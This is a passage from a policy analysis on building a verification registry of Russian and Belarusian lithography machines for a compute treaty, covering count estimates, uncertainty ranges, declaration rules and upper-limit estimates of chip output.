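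The estimate of 7.5 tools is also imprecise because the lists are short. If the country had 10 tools, two independent lists of 6 and 5 would still share at least four about a quarter of the time. The chance is about 6% with 14 tools and falls below 5% only at 15. At a 5% cutoff, the lists are therefore compatible with any total from 7 to 14.

One mistaken match also changes the estimate a lot. If one of the four shared entries turned out to be two different machines with similar names, the overlap would fall to three and the estimate would rise to 10. This could easily happen in Russia, where machines are named inconsistently. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If two lists cover the same kinds of tool but overlap little, inspectors have probably missed a lot, but a large overlap doesn't show that they have found everything.

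### Recording the uncertainty

The next table gives a starting count for Russia based on public traces and the reasoning above. High confidence means perhaps a one in ten chance that the true number lies outside the range, medium about one in four, and low a nearly even chance. These are judgements, and inspectors with better sources should change them.

| Machines in Russia, early December 2026 | Public evidence | Plausible range | Confidence |
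|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm stepper | One prototype | 1–2 | High |
| ZNTC electron-beam machines | Two prototypes | 2–3 | Medium |
| Complete Progress STP-350s | At least one | 1–3 | Medium |
| Planar 800 nm steppers in use | More than 20 delivered by 2022 | 15–40 | Low |
| Old ASML machines | Several | None worth giving | – |

The two prototype lasers could mean that there is a second 130 nm stepper, although it is more likely that one laser is a spare. The STP-350 is harder to count. ZNTC has sold two and must have had at least one development machine, but that machine could be one of the two sold. Technopolis Moscow's announcement, *The first Russian photolithograph with a resolution of 350 nanometers*, quotes the city's mayor as saying that the machine already had a confirmed customer and that work was under way to adapt its processes to that customer's needs.

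The last row has the weakest public evidence, though it may cover the best machines in the country. ASML's sales records could improve that evidence more than any Russian document, because they should show how many machines the company originally delivered there, though they would not fully account for resales.

### Prototypes and rebuilt machines

A registry needs a rule for when a prototype counts as a machine. The first exposure of a wafer is a sensible point, because by then the lens, stage and light source work together. The state would already have reported the development contract, so the entry would change from project to prototype. If engineers later took the machine apart, the lens and laser would stay listed separately until inspectors had seen them destroyed or installed in another machine.

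Without serial numbers, a rebuilt prototype can look like two machines. In October 2024 a deputy industry minister told CNews that Lassard's laser would go onto ZNTC's 350 nm machine, which could then make 130 nm chips. But the 2021 contract describes the 130 nm stepper as a separate machine. ZNTC would have needed a new lens either way, because one designed for a 355 nm laser would be useless at 193 nm. But it could have reused the frame and stages. If it did, one STP-350 became the 130 nm prototype, and the total is one lower.

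Old foreign machines with new domestic parts raise a similar question. According to the same interview, Mikron and other Russian companies were interested in Lassard's lasers. Since no Russian-built 193 nm machine was available, they presumably wanted the lasers for their ASML scanners. A PAS 5500 with a Lassard laser and Planar electronics is still one machine, and in many ways still an ASML machine. The registry should keep its original serial number and record the date of each part replacement.

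The projection lens is the best part for identifying a machine because it sets the aperture, lasts for decades, and is the part Russia and Belarus find hardest to make. If the lens is replaced, inspectors should treat the result as a new machine and look for the old lens. Lasers are a worse guide because Lassard's planned five a year could all go into old scanners, and counting them would then overstate the number of new steppers.

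### Which state declares a joint machine?

Dexter reported that Russia's first deputy prime minister credited the 130 nm prototype to both Russia and Belarus. On the same day, a РИА Новости headline called it a Russian machine. The industry uses such labels just as loosely. The 2016 paper on Planar's mask tools, published in a Russian journal, calls them "domestic" although Planar is Belarusian.

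The state where a machine stands should therefore declare it, regardless of the machine's national origin, because only that state can let inspectors in. Russia would declare the 130 nm prototype in Zelenograd, and Belarus would declare anything in Planar's workshops and demonstration centre in Minsk. When a machine or a projection lens crossed the border, both states would report it, and the registry would move the entry only after the two reports matched. This would prevent double counting and stop each state from leaving the declaration to the other.

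Matching reports would be weaker evidence here than in Iraq, where inspectors could rely on double reporting because many of the suppliers' governments distrusted Iraq. Russia and Belarus are close allies that fund the program together, and they could agree to leave a machine out, so comparing their reports would reveal mistakes more reliably than deception.

A baseline is harder to set if only Russia or only Belarus joins the treaty. Russia, for example, could sign, leave its development machines in Minsk and truthfully declare that it had none at home. Members should therefore also report machines abroad that their companies own or have paid for. Inspectors still couldn't visit machines in a non-member state, so those entries would have a lower confidence level.

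### Keeping the list current

A baseline from early December 2026 would be out of date within weeks. The first STP-350 was due to leave for Mapper that month, the 130 nm contract was due to end, and the second STP-350 was due in about March 2027. If the electron-beam machines were tested on schedule, they may already have left Zelenograd.

A move, a sale, a new lens or the end of a machine's life should each require a report, perhaps within 30 days, because yearly updates are too slow. Inspectors could also use the delivery contract to know which events to expect. ZNTC's sale to Industry Solutions covers delivery, installation and commissioning, according to www1.ru (2025), so inspectors can expect three dated events and ask about any that are not reported.

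Confidence in an entry should also fall with time. An entry for a site that nobody has visited for two years may still be correct, but the registry shouldn't present it as being as certain as one inspected last week. The simplest way to show this is to print the date of the last visit beside every entry and widen the range for the whole country each year.

### Closed records and states outside the treaty

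Russia could close its procurement records at any time. If it had done so in 2021, outsiders would still know from speeches that a 130 nm prototype existed, that it had a Russian excimer laser and a Belarusian partner, and when its tests were due. They would not know the price, the stages or the sites, and they might not know about the electron-beam machines at all.

A treaty body should therefore copy the contract cards now, while they are open, and note when a record disappears. A record may be closed only to protect suppliers from sanctions, but several closures around one company would be a reason to look at that company more closely.

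Some states will never join, and others will join but refuse access. For these states, the treaty's members would have to estimate the baseline themselves from papers, foreign suppliers' records, satellite images, former employees and the chips themselves. Members could use the estimate to decide how much unseen computing power to allow for, if it gave an upper limit as well as a best guess, but it could not support an accusation that a state had hidden a particular machine.

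A rough upper limit is good enough for 130 nm machines. Suppose inspectors lost sight of the Russian program at the end of 2026 and assumed that every Lassard laser went into a new stepper. Russia would start with two steppers, add five a year, and have 17 by the end of 2029. At the earlier estimate of 7,800 H100-equivalents a year for twenty machines, these could add about 6,600 a year, or 0.02% of the world's 2026 output. Lassard might make more lasers than planned, but even if the estimate were ten times too low, the share would be only about 0.2%. Members could plan around that without any visits, unless a treaty had stopped most other production.

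The same method would fail for immersion scanners. By the earlier figures for 28 nm chips, one slow immersion scanner could supply about 32,000 H100-equivalents a year, four times as many as all twenty 130 nm steppers. A range of one to three would be acceptable for Russia's present machines, but for an immersion program, members would need to know which end of that range was right, and they probably couldn't learn that from an outside estimate.
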